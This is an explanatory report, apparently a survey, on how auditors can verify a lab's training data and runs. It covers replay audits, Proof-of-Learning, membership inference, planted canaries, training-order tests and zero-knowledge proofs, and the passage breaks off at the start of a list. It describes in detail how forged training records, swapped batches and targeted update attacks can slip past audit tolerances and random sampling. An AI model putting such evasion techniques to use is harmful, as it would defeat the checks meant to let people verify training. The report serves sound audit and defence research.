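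A content credential is a signed record of who or what made a single image or other media file, when, and from which sources, in a format called C2PA. It can also state whether the creator permits AI training. Balan and colleagues report that several camera manufacturers, Adobe's Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E attach these credentials automatically. A lab could use them to support a claim that its images came from real cameras. However, cropping or resizing an image breaks the link to the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but the auditor then has to trust that software.

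An outside body could also certify where a lab gets its data. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public trust that would collect web pages and human feedback, license them to developers, and certify companies that trained only on this data, much as Fair Trade labels do for goods. The trust would still need to check whether a developer had added other data. Chan and colleagues proposed doing this by repeating parts of the training run, but acknowledged that no method of choosing which parts to repeat had a formal security guarantee.

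### Near-duplicates, deletions and moving data

Hashes match only exact copies, so a newspaper that compared hashes of its articles with a lab's would miss every reformatted copy. A lab could likewise present a thousand trivial variations of one comparison as a thousand separate records, and the tree would not reveal that they were nearly identical. C2PA allows a looser match, based on a watermark or a content fingerprint, that can identify an image after editing. Because such a match can survive changes, it cannot prove that the file is unchanged.

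Deletion also makes auditing harder. If a user withdraws consent and the lab erases that person's comparisons, the published root stays the same, and the lab can still open the other records as long as it keeps the hashes of the erased ones. If it also destroys the erased records' salts, nobody can use those hashes to confirm a guess about what the user wrote. But an auditor whose sample includes an erased record can't inspect it, and has to judge whether the lab's reason for erasing it is genuine.

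The lab can publish a new root for the reduced dataset, though comparing the two versions may be awkward. Ali and Cassioli include each row's number in its hash, so when they deleted one row from a 20-row table, their software marked between 11 and 15 rows in each column as changed. Gan and Ghodsi avoid this with lattice hashing, in which the hash of a dataset is the sum of its records' hashes, so removing a record only requires subtracting its hash. But a sum gives no short proof that a particular record is in the dataset, so lattice hashing cannot replace a Merkle tree for opening single records. Neither method removes what a model has already learned from the deleted data. Balan and colleagues treat proof of this removal as a separate stage, called unlearning.

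Some datasets also grow during training. *OVIG* has the developer commit to the dataset, the random seeds and the data order before training starts, which determines every batch in advance. This does not suit user feedback on a deployed model, though Chan and colleagues expected developers to keep using such feedback for updates. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) groups entries from the training log into Merkle trees and publishes only the roots, so nobody can secretly edit the log afterwards, but the auditor still depends on the lab to log everything. The published value stays the same size, while the stored log grows with the number of events.

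### Cost and maturity

Hashing is unlikely to take much computing time. Ali and Cassioli's program, which runs in a web browser, took about one second to process a table of 800 rows and 10 columns when it hashed every cell, and a tenth of a second when it hashed whole rows. The time grew in proportion to the number of rows, so at those rates a table with a million rows would take about 21 minutes to hash by cell or 2 minutes by row.

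Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts. With small batches, authentication took 13% of the loading and preparation time for the images and 5% for the texts, compared with 41% and 76% for the conventional method on an ordinary processor. The extra data increased storage by 5% to 6.5%. Ali and Cassioli used files smaller than 2 megabytes and registered roots only on a test blockchain. Both teams tested tools they had built, and neither approached the scale of pre-training.

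Model signing is in commercial use, while systems for committing to training data are mostly prototypes. Keeping a commitment usable may be harder than computing it. A lab has to preserve the exact form of every record, along with its salt, for as long as an auditor might ask to see the record. If the lab loses a salt or changes a format without keeping the original, it can no longer show that an honest record matches the commitment, and the auditor may be unable to tell the mistake from concealment.

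## Can an auditor check a training run by repeating parts of it?

An auditor can check whether the committed data and settings produced a model by repeating some of the training and comparing the results with the record. This is called replay. Berghoff's partial check in 2020 was an early version. Researchers have since replayed the fine-tuning of language models with up to 14 billion weights. They have also shown that forged records can pass some of the checks.

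### How a replay audit works

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, set out a typical procedure. They have in mind a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a language model and wants evidence that the company did the work as agreed. With the company in the lab's place, the audit runs as follows:

1. Before training, the two sides fix the starting model, the settings and the dataset.
2. During training, the lab commits to a record of every step and saves a checkpoint every few steps.
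3. When training ends, the lab seals the record by handing over hashes that cover all the steps in order.
4. The auditor then draws the steps to check, using random numbers that nobody could have predicted.
5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training from there up to the chosen step, and compares the results with the record.

The lab has to seal the record before the random draw of steps to check. Otherwise, it could carry out those steps honestly and cheat on the rest. The full design takes its random numbers from a public beacon, a service that publishes new ones at fixed times. The prototype generated its own random numbers after sealing the record.

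To repeat part of a training run, an auditor needs a checkpoint that holds more than the model's weights. It should also include the running averages of past updates, the schedule that sets the size of the next update, the state of the random number generator and the run's place in the data. If any of these is missing, the replay can diverge from the original run even when no one has cheated.

An auditor cannot detect a false step by replaying only the steps after it. Suppose the lab skips the update at step 51 and then trains properly. Every later step follows correctly from the weights before it, so an auditor who replays steps 60 to 200 will find nothing wrong. The auditor has to replay the stretch that contains step 51 to detect the skipped update.

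The chance of catching a cheating lab therefore depends on how many steps are bad and how many the auditor checks. If *k* of *N* steps would fail a check and the auditor draws *s* steps at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible draws that contain only good steps. Xia and colleagues give the example in the first row of the table, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

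| Steps checked out of 200 | 1 bad step | 5 bad steps | 10 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 50 | 25% | 77% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

Replaying from a checkpoint also covers the steps in between, which can improve these odds. In an example from Xia and colleagues with a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks had a 55% chance of covering at least one of five bad steps.

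Replaying random steps is much better at exposing widespread cheating than a handful of altered steps. If a lab falsified five steps out of a million, an auditor who replayed a random 5% of the run would miss all five about 77% of the time. If the lab falsified 5% of its steps, 59 random checks would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. The length of the run makes little difference in either case.

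### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

The formula assumes that a bad step always fails when the auditor replays it. Early work on replay showed that this is hard to guarantee.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a company whose model had been stolen to prove that it had trained the model. The company would keep its checkpoints, the order of its data batches and its settings. A thief who had only the final weights would have to invent such a record. The paper also proposed using the method to check work that a model's owner had distributed among untrusted machines.

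Hardware introduces small errors, so a replay rarely matches the record exactly, and the auditor accepts any result that comes close enough. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition as

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ stands for the recorded weights before an update, xᵢ for the data, g for the training rule and θᵢ₊₁ for the recorded weights afterwards. The distance d between θᵢ₊₁ and the auditor's result must not exceed the tolerance ε. The auditor sets ε above the error that an honest replay produces and far below the distance between the weights of two separate training runs.

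Jia and colleagues suggested saving computing power by replaying only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because they expected a forged record to contain unusually large jumps. They concluded from a mathematical analysis and experiments that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

Other researchers contradicted this within months. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported forged records that took significantly less work to produce than honest ones. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included all seven researchers behind the original method, found that these forgeries depended on lenient settings, which an auditor could tighten. But the team also produced forgeries that passed under a range of settings and took a fraction of the work of the earlier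 ones.

Fang and colleagues traced the problem partly to the tolerance, which leaves room for false updates as well as honest errors. Nobody had a precise enough model of hardware noise to set the tolerance well. They also blamed the rule for choosing updates, because a forger who knew it could influence which updates the auditor checked. And nobody had proved that a person who knows the final weights can't find an easier route to them than training. Fang and colleagues concluded that no version of the method could be provably secure until researchers better understood how neural networks train.

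Choosing which parts to repeat at random, after the lab has sealed its record, prevents a forger from steering the checks. Fang and colleagues also considered commitments promising, especially commitments to the dataset. Neither measure establishes how much difference between the original and repeated results an auditor can safely tolerate, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version of the method that resists forgery as a task for future research.

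### Proof-of-Training-Data

A lab under audit can cheat more easily than a thief because it has the true training record and may be willing to spend more than the cost of training to hide what it did. Shavit therefore set a harder goal, that the auditor should accept only the original record or one very close to it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed the data part of this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and called it Proof-of-Training-Data.

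One of Choi and colleagues' fixes restricts the lab's choice of random seed, the number from which training software derives its random choices. Forgers of Proof-of-Learning records had exploited their freedom to choose the starting weights and to invent or reorder data. Under the fix, the lab must compute the seed from the hashes of all its training records and a short number it chooses. The seed then determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one record completely changes the order, so the lab can't adjust its data to suit the path that training takes.

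The other repair is a test that takes little compute and can be applied to every stretch of the run. A language model fits text that it has just trained on slightly better than other text, and this advantage fades as training continues. The auditor samples the records that the lab claims to have used in a given stretch. The model's error on them should drop more from the checkpoint before the stretch to the one after it than its error on text that the lab held out of training. If the lab invented the later checkpoint, this extra drop will be missing.

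Choi and colleagues tried the test on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on the published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion. With a 1% sample of the data, their new checks used 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. The checks detected records that joined two separate runs and records with invented checkpoints between real ones, both known attacks on Proof-of-Learning. They could also distinguish honest stretches of training from those where the lab had skipped a small part of the declared data. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when updates are smaller.

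The low-compute test works only on records that the lab has disclosed, so an auditor looking for undeclared data has to use replay. In the GPT-2 experiments, replay detected a 5% addition of data from a different source to a single stretch of training, and a 50% addition from the same source. But the auditor has to replay the stretch that contains the added data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches and can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). The seed method also requires each dataset to exist before the lab trains on it, which rules out reinforcement learning.

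Liu and Sharma found that the low-compute test from 2023 did not reliably detect added data. *OVIG* describes a more targeted attack, in which a dishonest company alters some of the updates to change the model's answers to chosen inputs, while staying within the limits the auditor's check allows. On a language model, the attack succeeded 86% of the time under the 2023 test, the same rate as with no check. The experiment used the test alone, whereas Choi and colleagues combine it with replay, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

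The finished models showed little sign of the attack. When the attack changed an image classifier's answers to all ten chosen pictures, the classifier's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the numbers used in training to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

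Different chips arrange long sums differently, which can change the results. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same chip can give different results when it schedules work differently, and that outsiders often do not know exactly how the hardware adds numbers. Each training update starts from the result of the last one, so small differences can grow during a long replay.

One answer is to make the lab and the auditor calculate in exactly the same way. Any mismatch then counts against the lab, which can't hide a false update among rounding errors. Allen and colleagues describe RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of operations so that different kinds of chip give identical results. Another method calculates at higher precision, rounds the intermediate results and logs some of the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. These logs can be very large. *OVIG*, which uses a more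 tolerant check, reports that the logging method needed 4.75 times as much extra computation as its own method and about 1,149 times as much storage.

Xia and colleagues have the trainer and auditor use matching chips and software, with settings that force a fixed order of calculation. This setup slowed the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model by 13.4% to 49.9%, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the fixed order, while hashing the record and saving checkpoints added less than 1%. All 2,100 steps they replayed, on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, matched the original bit for bit.

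The auditor needs the same type of chip as the lab, which may be impractical if the lab designs its own chips. *Hawkeye* could eventually relax this requirement, because it reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA chips exactly on an ordinary processor.

### Accepting a measured difference

*OVIG* instead allows the two results to differ by a measured amount. It compares gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error. It uses gradients rather than weights because the calculations that turn a gradient into new weights can shrink the difference a false update makes. The auditor looks at the whole range of differences, from the smallest to the largest, because a single distance can obscure large changes to a few weights.

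The team set the limits by running honest training on nine types of NVIDIA chip and one from AMD, measuring how far the gradients differed, and tripling these differences to allow a margin. Even without the margin, fewer than 0.5% of honest steps exceeded the limits. With the margin, limits measured on one dataset wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest stretches on another.

The company doing the training saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, and a committee of five replays a random 5% of the segments between checkpoints. For a modelled run of a million steps, which fine-tuned about 25 million weights of a larger language model, the system added 14.3% to the computation. The checkpoints took up 46 gigabytes, compared with about 91 terabytes if one had been saved at every step.

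No attack succeeded against OVIG in its tests, which included the targeted attack and several shortcuts, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch or reusing an old update. For comparison, the tests also ran the targeted attack against a check based on Proof-of-Learning's distance between weights. On the language model, this check stopped every attempt when the auditor compared weights after each step, but none when the auditor compared them only every 2,000 steps.

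These success rates apply when the committee replays a stretch that contains cheating. A run of a million steps has 500 stretches, and the committee replays 25 of them. If the company cheated in only one, the committee would miss it 95% of the time. *OVIG* compensates with a financial penalty. In the example, the company puts down a deposit of about $493 and loses at least part of it if a check fails. That might deter a contractor who wants to save on computing costs. But the deposit has to grow with what the company could gain by cheating, so a lab hiding a valuable secret would have to put down far more.

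The design also depends on most committee members being honest. It does not cover attacks on the running averages and other values that training software stores alongside the weights.

### Choosing where to look

An auditor who picks steps at random will mostly replay honest ones. Xia and colleagues try to improve on this with ReplayAudit, which uses figures that training software already produces. It ranks steps by how abruptly the model's error changed and how unusual the size of the update was, then draws 80% of its checks from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from the remaining steps. The lab supplies these figures and could falsify them, so they only guide the choice of steps, and the replay determines whether a step passes.

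The ranking's benefit depends on how the lab cheats. Xia and colleagues altered steps in short training runs of a 1.5-billion-weight model and calculated how many checks would have a 90% chance of including at least one altered step. When they quadrupled the size of the updates at five steps, the ranking cut the number of checks from 37 to 12 and the audit time by 49%, compared with a purely random audit. With ten such steps, it cut the checks from 20 to 6 and the time by 67%. Skipped updates did not stand out in the ranking, so with five of them the auditor needed 46 checks instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer.

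The ranking could save as much as these figures show, but an auditor should not expect it to. Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor would not know. They also timed all the audits on a single honest run of 100 steps.

They tested the complete system on a 7-billion-weight model, again for 100 steps, after planting two false reports and one skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the lab had reported an update of size zero. By then it had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. The same ten checks would be a much smaller share of a longer run, but they would be less likely to find a single false step.

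### Replay on the lab's own computers

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, repeats some updates while training is still under way. A second program runs beside the training software on the lab's computers. At every update, it records hashes of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. It then draws a random number that depends on what it has just recorded, and in about 1% of cases it immediately repeats the update. This produces a certificate that an auditor can check on one ordinary processor core, without repeating any training.

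The fingerprint condenses the weights in each part of the model into a smaller set of numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that a false change must either alter the fingerprint or affect many weights at once, which makes a replay more likely to expose it. In one test, they tried to change a model's behaviour without altering the fingerprint, but could not make a meaningful change without detection.

On a model with 2.02 billion weights, trained on two chips, the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times the memory. In experiments that added, removed or swapped training text, it almost always detected the cheating once the amount of text changed reached a level that earlier research had found was enough to poison a model. Unlike most work on replay, the system covers pre-training as well as fine-tuning.

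The system's main weakness is that the lab controls the computer that runs the second program. The security proof assumes that this program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. To make the system fast, Liu and Sharma instead used obfuscated software, which is scrambled so that its user cannot easily extract its secret keys or alter it. They describe this as an engineering assumption. The low overhead therefore applies to a version whose security depends on the obfuscation. A lab that defeated the obfuscation might be able to produce a valid certificate for a false record.

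### What the auditor has to see

Most replay audits require the lab to reveal what it wants to keep secret. Xia and colleagues give the auditor the checkpoints and data for every stretch that it replays, and *OVIG* leaves privacy during audits to future work. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor receives all the training data, code and checkpoints, and can be trusted with them. This is a small problem when a customer checks a contractor, since the customer supplied the data and will own the result, but a lab that trains its own model would have to give an outsider its most valuable files.

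Training Witnesses hides more, but what it can certify depends on how much the lab discloses.

| What the lab releases | What an outsider can check with the certificate |
|---|---|
| Training data, procedure and weights | Which data the lab trained on, and whether it kept test questions out |
| Weights and architecture | Whether it kept test questions out |
| Answers through an API | Neither |

The certificate includes a hash of every short passage in the training data so that an auditor can check for test questions. The auditor hashes the test questions in the same way and looks for matches. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. Anyone with the certificate can also find out whether the lab trained on a text they already have, which a lab facing copyright claims may not want. Because the auditor needs the weights, a lab that keeps them secret can't use Liu and Sharma's method.

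Shavit proposed a way to replay training without showing the auditor either the data or the weights. The lab and the auditor would use a computing cluster that both trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The check would work as follows:

1. The lab gives the auditor hashes of its data, settings and checkpoints, along with a few basic figures, such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints.
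2. The auditor uses these to choose which stretches to replay.
3. The lab loads the real files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster replays the chosen stretches, runs any other tests that the two sides have agreed, and reports only whether the lab passed.

The agreed tests could include searching the training text for code that exploits security flaws. The auditor would learn the result without reading the text.

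A neutral third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it together. Some systems instead run part of the check inside a secure enclave. Shavit expected that each type of training chip might need its own cluster, and that the lab would have to store checkpoints of perhaps several terabytes each until the auditor had finished. He thought labs would accept 1% overhead much more readily than 20%. The 2026 systems add roughly 13% to 50% to the time or computation, and none includes such a cluster.

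The cluster protects secrets but does not make it any harder for a lab to cheat on the replay. Shavit left open how to design a check that is both efficient and provably secure. He suggested that auditors could keep some tests secret in the meantime. A lab has to commit to its record before it knows how the auditor will examine it, and the risk of an unexpected test might deter cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

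### Training runs that the lab does not mention

A lab could pass a replay audit on one training run without declaring another. To detect undeclared runs, Shavit proposes that each training chip save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of the lab's chips, and the lab would have to produce a training record that accounts for every hash they found. If it could not, the inspectors would have evidence of an undeclared run.

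The number of inspections needed depends on what share of the lab's chips the run used. If that share was *q* and every chip saved at least one hash, then *s* random inspections would find a chip from the run with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*. Shavit also allowed for chips that had saved nothing, and calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 24,300 inspections a year. Catching a run about 30 times larger would take 771.

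Such inspections would not expose undeclared fine-tuning, which a lab can do on a few chips, including consumer chips that the scheme would not monitor.

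## What can the finished model reveal about its training data?

A replay audit needs the lab's training record, but other tests need only the finished model and some text to try on it, so outsiders can sometimes run them without the lab's help. These tests use the probability that a language model assigns to every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training on a text usually raises those probabilities.

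### Testing a single document

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on commercial classification services when the tester could only submit inputs and see the predictions.

For a language model, the simplest test averages the logarithm of the probability of each token in a document and counts the document as used if the average is high enough. This mostly measures how predictable the document is. A nursery rhyme will score higher than a legal contract whether or not the lab trained on either. A better test subtracts the score from a reference model that did not train on the document:

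score(*d*) = L_target(*d*) − L_reference(*d*)

Here L is the average log-probability per token of document *d*. The tester needs a suitable reference model and the token probabilities, which come from the weights or from an API that returns them.

Researchers usually report two measures of a test's accuracy. One is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document that wasn't used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The other is the share of training documents that the test catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of unused documents.

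In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues measured both in an unusually well-controlled experiment. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly by source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The model's developer had already published a run on the same data without these additions, which provided a nearly perfect reference model.

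Among documents the model had seen once, the test had an AUC of 0.767 but detected only 3.8% at a 1% false-positive rate. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566. If a lab had trained on 200 of 100,000 documents, the better test would flag about 8 of the 200 at the same false-positive rate, along with about 1,000 documents the lab had never used.

Repetition makes detection much easier. In a smaller set of scientific papers, the test caught 6% of those that appeared once, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These figures are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs. Detection also depends on the type of text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, they caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers.

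Better methods may not help much. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used up to 256 reference models to attack a model with 140 million weights, and the AUC never reached 0.7. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. The best test averaged 0.68, and much of that score came from curated maths problems, which were far easier to detect than other data.

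### Why a high score is not proof

To accuse a lab of using a document, an outsider has to know how often the test would flag the document if the lab had not used it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can measure this false-positive rate for a commercial model. Measuring it directly would mean retraining the model many times without the document, but outsiders do not know the rest of the data or the training procedure and could not afford the computing power. Banaei and colleagues could report a false-positive rate only because they controlled the training.

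Testers often use a substitute, such as articles published after the lab stopped collecting data. Newer articles mention newer events, so a model may predict them less well than older articles even if it trained on neither. Shi and colleagues found that, on one collection of web pages about mathematics, poorly matched comparison data raised one test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31.

An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with this method by supposing that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from reviews, encyclopaedias and fan sites.

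Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests for whether a record was used in training often flagged unused records that closely resembled used ones. A lab accused of training on a document could therefore respond by showing that the test also flags documents the lab could not have used.

### Testing a whole collection

A publisher may care more about whether a lab used its archive than about whether it used one article. Dataset inference can test for this by combining weak evidence from many documents. When Banaei and colleagues compared the average scores of 20 used and 20 unused documents, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.990.

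They also calculated how many matched pairs a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a lab had trained on a collection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number depended on the reference model.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| A published checkpoint from before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
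| The nearly identical run without the added documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Outsiders cannot build the second or third kind of reference model if the lab keeps its data secret. A publisher also may not have unused documents that match the used ones. The lack of a match matters more for collections, because a larger sample does not remove a consistent bias. In the experiment, training on scientific papers raised the scores of papers outside the training data by an average of 0.042 per token, and including a paper added only another 0.023. A tester without matched papers could easily conclude that the lab had used a collection when it had only used similar work.

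### Planted markers

Data owners can supply the missing comparison by adding a random marker, called a canary, to their data before they publish it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that attaches a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model later, the site compares the probability the model gives to the attached number with the probabilities it gives to other numbers the site could have drawn.

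If the lab did not train on the marked article, the real number is no different from the other candidates, so its rank is random. The chance that it lands among the top *k* of *N* candidates is then at most *k*/*N*. For example, if the site accuses a lab only when the number ranks in the top 10 of 1,000, a lab that did not train on the article has at most a 1% chance of being accused. The site needs token probabilities from the model, but no knowledge of the lab's other data. The number must also be meaningless and hidden from readers, for instance in the page's code, so that people do not copy it elsewhere.

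The formula limits false accusations but does not show how many of the articles used in training the test will miss. The results on repetition suggest that a marker that appears once may often leave too weak a trace to detect.

A watermark spreads the marker through the text. The owner generates text with a language model while slightly favouring words from a randomly chosen list, and a model trained on enough of this text learns to favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite a method that could detect watermarked data with high confidence when it made up as little as 5% of the training text. Few publishers could supply 5% of a pre-training dataset, though a contractor might supply that much of a fine-tuning set. Sharma (2026) notes in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* that owners have to plant watermarks in advance and that others can remove them.

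Owners who planted nothing in their data can try to make the model reproduce their text. Zhang and colleagues accept a reproduced passage as sound evidence if it is long and unusual and the prompt is too short to have revealed it. They give no general error rate, and the test works only if the model has memorised the passage. Shen and colleagues report misleading verbatim matches, so a short match proves little.

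### The order of the training data

Labs usually shuffle their data before training, which provides randomness without anyone having to plant it. Models also tend to retain more from data seen later in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses these two facts to test whether one model derives from another's training run. The test measures the probability that the suspect model gives each text in a sample of the training data, then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order.

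If the suspect model is unrelated to the run, the random order cannot predict its probabilities. The distribution of the correlation is then known, which gives an exact p-value, the chance of a correlation at least that strong by luck. The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for fine-tuned versions of the Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases.

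The order test also contradicted a published claim about training data. According to its documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped trained on a version of the Pile dataset with duplicates removed, but the test strongly suggested that it had trained on the original version (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The tester needs to know the training order, which most labs keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that a lab disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The tester does not need the model's weights and can estimate its probabilities from an API that returns only text. But the guarantee assumes that the order was random and nobody chose it to fit the result. If a lab supplies the order as evidence for its own claim, it should have committed to the order before training.

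Liu and Sharma point out that neither the order test nor Choi and colleagues' memorisation test rules out undeclared additions to the training data, because the declared data can leave the expected trace even when other data leave traces too.

### Can a lab forge its training history?

A lab accused of training on a document could produce a false training record that omits it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed why such a record might look convincing. Each training step updates the model using the average effect of a batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average, just as 2 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 5. The lab could therefore keep its real checkpoints but replace every batch in the record that contained the document with one that did not. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls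 this approximate forgery when the two updates are close and exact forgery when they are identical.

Thudi and colleagues studied unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from a model. They concluded that neither the weights nor the checkpoints can prove that a lab left a record out, because different data can produce the same weights and checkpoints. An auditor would have to check the procedure itself.

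*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* applied the idea to denials and reported that forged records could be used to deny training on at least 98.8% of the images in a dataset of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in a dataset of small photographs. The method failed for unusual images, because nothing else in the data had a similar effect on training.

Later work disputed how well these forgeries would survive an audit. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a training step, and reports that these conditions held at every checkpoint sampled. Baluta, who presented the work, proposed using it to settle copyright disputes. The paper concerns exact forgery, but an auditor who allows for hardware noise also has to worry about approximate forgery.

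*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in forged records with the noise in honest replays. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times as large as the noise, so an auditor could easily detect them. The gap was smaller in bfloat16, a low-precision number format widely used for large language models, and replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than the noise.

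The auditor also has to set the tolerance correctly. In one of Suliman and colleagues' examples, an auditor who measured noise only on their own chip would reject an honest run from another type of chip, because the real difference was about 100 times as large as that noise. Their largest model had fewer than 6 million weights, so these figures may not hold for large models.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason to expect forgery to be difficult. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the share of possible records able to imitate another record's effect shrinks at least as fast as

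ε^((*d*−*r*)/2)

where ε is the permitted error, *d* is the number of values that describe a record, and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 100, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this limit by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger who found such records would probably have to use strange-looking data, which an auditor could notice. The theory treats records as continuous numbers, so it is less clear how well it applies to text.

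Known forgeries would therefore probably fail a careful replay audit, especially one in which honest replays match exactly. A lab that had committed to its data and their order before training could not swap batches without breaking the commitment. But these defences need the training record. An outsider with only the final weights can't replay the training or rule out that different data produced those weights.

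### Which claims can these tests support?

Tests on the finished model can sometimes support a lab's claim that it trained on a particular dataset. A strong result from a marker or a committed training order is good evidence for such a claim. A high membership score for a single document is much weaker evidence.

The same results can contradict a lab's claim that it excluded certain data. If a lab says it never trained on a newspaper's articles, but the model ranks the newspaper's hidden numbers far above the alternatives, that is evidence against the claim. The lab might not have lied, because it could have obtained the articles from another site that copied them.

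A negative result does little to confirm that a lab excluded a document. Banaei and colleagues' most sensitive single-document test allowed for the noise in each document's score and used a separate threshold for each source. At a 1% false-positive rate, it still missed about 69% of the documents the model had seen once. None of these tests can show that a lab used no other data, because testers can only try texts or markers they already have.

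### Tests on feedback data

Shi and colleagues tried membership inference on one set of preference data, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. OLMo 2's developers had trained the model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model. The tests averaged an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and those that worked best on other data did no better here. The result for the smallest model is based on 113 examples used in training and 113 that were not.

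The better tests reached an average of 0.90 on a set of maths problems from the reinforcement learning stage. But a program can check the answers to such problems, so this result gives little evidence about human or AI judgements. Kuditipudi and colleagues included models fine-tuned on preferences but tested for the order of the pre-training data, not for the preferences.

Even a successful membership test would show only that a text was in the training data. In the example of the 100,000 medical comparisons, it might reveal that the lab used a particular pair of answers, but not which answer was preferred or whether a doctor made the choice.

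## How can a lab prove that it trained as claimed without showing the data?

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a hidden model came from running a published training program on a hidden dataset that the lab had committed to. Like a complete replay, it can rule out undeclared data in the run, but the auditor doesn't see the data or weights or repeat any of the training. The lab needs extra computing power to produce the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step on a language model with billions of weights takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

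Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define the claim precisely. In slightly simplified notation, it consists of three equations:

C_D = Com(D; ρ)  C_M = Com(M; r)  M = Train(D)

The auditor knows the training program, Train, and the two commitments, C_D and C_M. Only the lab knows the dataset D, the model M, and the random numbers ρ and r that hide them. The proof shows that the lab knows values that satisfy all three equations at once.

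### From one training step to a short proof

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a process in five stages, and other systems follow much the same plan:
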